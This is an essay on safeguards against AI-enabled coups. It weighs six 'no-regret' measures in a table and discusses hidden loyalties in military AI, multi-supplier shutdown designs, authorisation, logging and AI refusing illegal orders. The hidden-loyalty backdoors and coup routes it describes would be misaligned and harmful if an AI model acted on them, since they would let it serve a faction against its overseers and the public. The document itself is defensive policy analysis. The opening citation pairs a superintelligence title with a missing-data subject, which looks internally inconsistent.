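In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) offer a better way to handle weak evidence, although their subject is missing data in surveys and medical trials. They object to researchers who choose a single set of probabilities with "little credible basis", and recommend weaker assumptions that leave a range of possible answers. They also note that decision theorists agree on rejecting any option that is never better than another and sometimes worse, but have no single best rule for choosing among the rest.

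Suppose lawmakers know only that *p* is between 0.5% and 10%. With *w* = 0.3, the package that costs 5 is worthwhile if *p* is 10% but not if it is 0.5%. A package that cost 1 and removed the same share of the risk would be worthwhile across the whole range, though only just at 0.5%. People who disagree about the threat could still agree on this second package.

### Testing the no-regret measures

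Some measures may be worth having even if *p* is zero. A *no-regret measure* has everyday benefits at least as large as its cost, so lawmakers don't need to estimate the threat, provided the measure doesn't increase the risk. This test is hard to pass, and supporters of a measure have a reason to exaggerate its everyday benefits.

Forethought has proposed versions of all six measures below. The verdicts are judgment calls, because there are no good figures for most of the costs and benefits.

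| Measure | Everyday benefit | Cost if no threat comes | Risk of capture | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers for military AI | Lower prices and a replacement if one fails | Duplicate vetting, training and maintenance | Low, but the government can favour the least demanding supplier | Passes |
| Multi-person authorisation | Catches mistakes, theft and rogue employees | Delay | Low, though an incumbent can appoint loyal approvers | Passes, except for urgent defence |
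| Usage logs | Help find errors and security breaches | Storage, and a tempting target for hackers | High if the incumbent can search them freely | Passes for official use, with independent custody |
| Whistleblower protection | Exposes fraud and unsafe products | Investigating false or malicious reports | Low if people can choose between channels | Passes |
| Government AI that obeys the law | Fewer unlawful decisions and lawsuits | Refusals when the law is unclear | High if the incumbent interprets the law | Passes in a narrow form |
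| Wide access to strategic capabilities | More competition and better advice for everyone | Help for criminals and hostile states | Low for open release, high if officials choose who gets access | Passes only for oversight bodies |

Armies already have good reasons to buy AI systems from more than one company, but doing so doesn't automatically prevent a coup. Suppose each supplier's system has an independent 5% chance of containing a hidden loyalty. With two suppliers, the chance that at least one system does is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, almost twice the risk with a single supplier. Adding a supplier could therefore make a coup more likely, since a small disloyal part of an army may be enough if the rest does nothing.

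Davidson suggested on AXRP that one company's AI could control each robot while another company's AI could shut it down. Both AIs would then have to be disloyal, which has a 0.25% chance, and serve the same person. Forethought adds that the suppliers need AI from different developers, because two contractors using the same model could share its hidden loyalty. Buying from several suppliers is a no-regret measure, but the shutdown arrangement isn't clearly one, because it could disable a working robot in battle.

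Banks require two people to approve large transfers, for reasons unrelated to coups. An AI company could also require two people to approve any use of a model without its usual restrictions, or any change to how the next model is trained. For military AI, Forethought suggests that larger changes in objectives could need more approvers. Multi-person authorisation would be dangerous for a system that has seconds to stop an incoming missile, so it should cover large deployments, especially domestic ones, and exempt immediate self-defence.

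A log of the orders given to government AI systems is useful whenever something goes wrong, whether that is an attempted power grab or a benefits system that wrongly cuts off 3,000 families. But a president could also use the log to find out which official had asked an AI system whether an order was legal, so an independent body should hold the logs and require a stated reason for each search. The case for logging does not extend to what private citizens ask chatbots, because those logs would give an incumbent a new means of surveillance.

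**Whistleblower protection.** This is probably the safest of the six, because it gives the incumbent no new power and pays for itself if it exposes a few expensive frauds. Whistleblowers should be able to report to a court or to members of more than one party, since the incumbent could use a single channel under its control to identify disloyal staff. The protection will become less useful against power grabs as AI replaces the people who might report them.

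Forethought proposes that AI systems alert independent bodies if someone asks for help with a coup, but it is uncertain whether the benefits would outweigh the harm from false alarms. If a system handled ten million requests a day and wrongly flagged one in a million, it would produce ten false alarms every day, perhaps for years without a real plot. Reviewers might stop taking the alerts seriously, or an official might use a false alarm against an innocent colleague.

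Government agencies already have to follow the law, so requiring their AI to refuse clearly illegal orders adds little to their obligations. Unclear cases are harder. Daniel Filan, host of AXRP, joked that he was only 90% sure the US Air Force was constitutional, since the Constitution mentions an army and a navy but no air force. He also pointed out that American independence was illegal under British law. Davidson agreed that safeguards should prevent blatant coups without making today's rules impossible to change.

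The narrow rule would require AI to refuse an order only when it is clearly illegal, and would leave disputes about what the law means to the courts. A broader rule, under which AI enforced every law on its own initiative, would fail the test because it would give the incumbent a tireless police force in a society where most people have probably broken some law.

**Wide access.** Forethought would usually share AI that is good at strategy widely, but would give powerful hacking tools first to the people who defend critical systems. It would have several government bodies oversee military AI, without making it generally available. Even openly releasing AI that is good at strategy could help a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service plan better, so it isn't clearly worth the risk if a power grab never becomes a threat.

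It is much easier to justify giving courts, official auditors and legislators of every major party access to AI as good as the president's. They could use the AI every day to read budgets and check the government's claims, and they already have some duty to handle sensitive material carefully. A fixed legal right to access would be safer than a list of trusted users, because an official who controls the list could remove the opposition from it.
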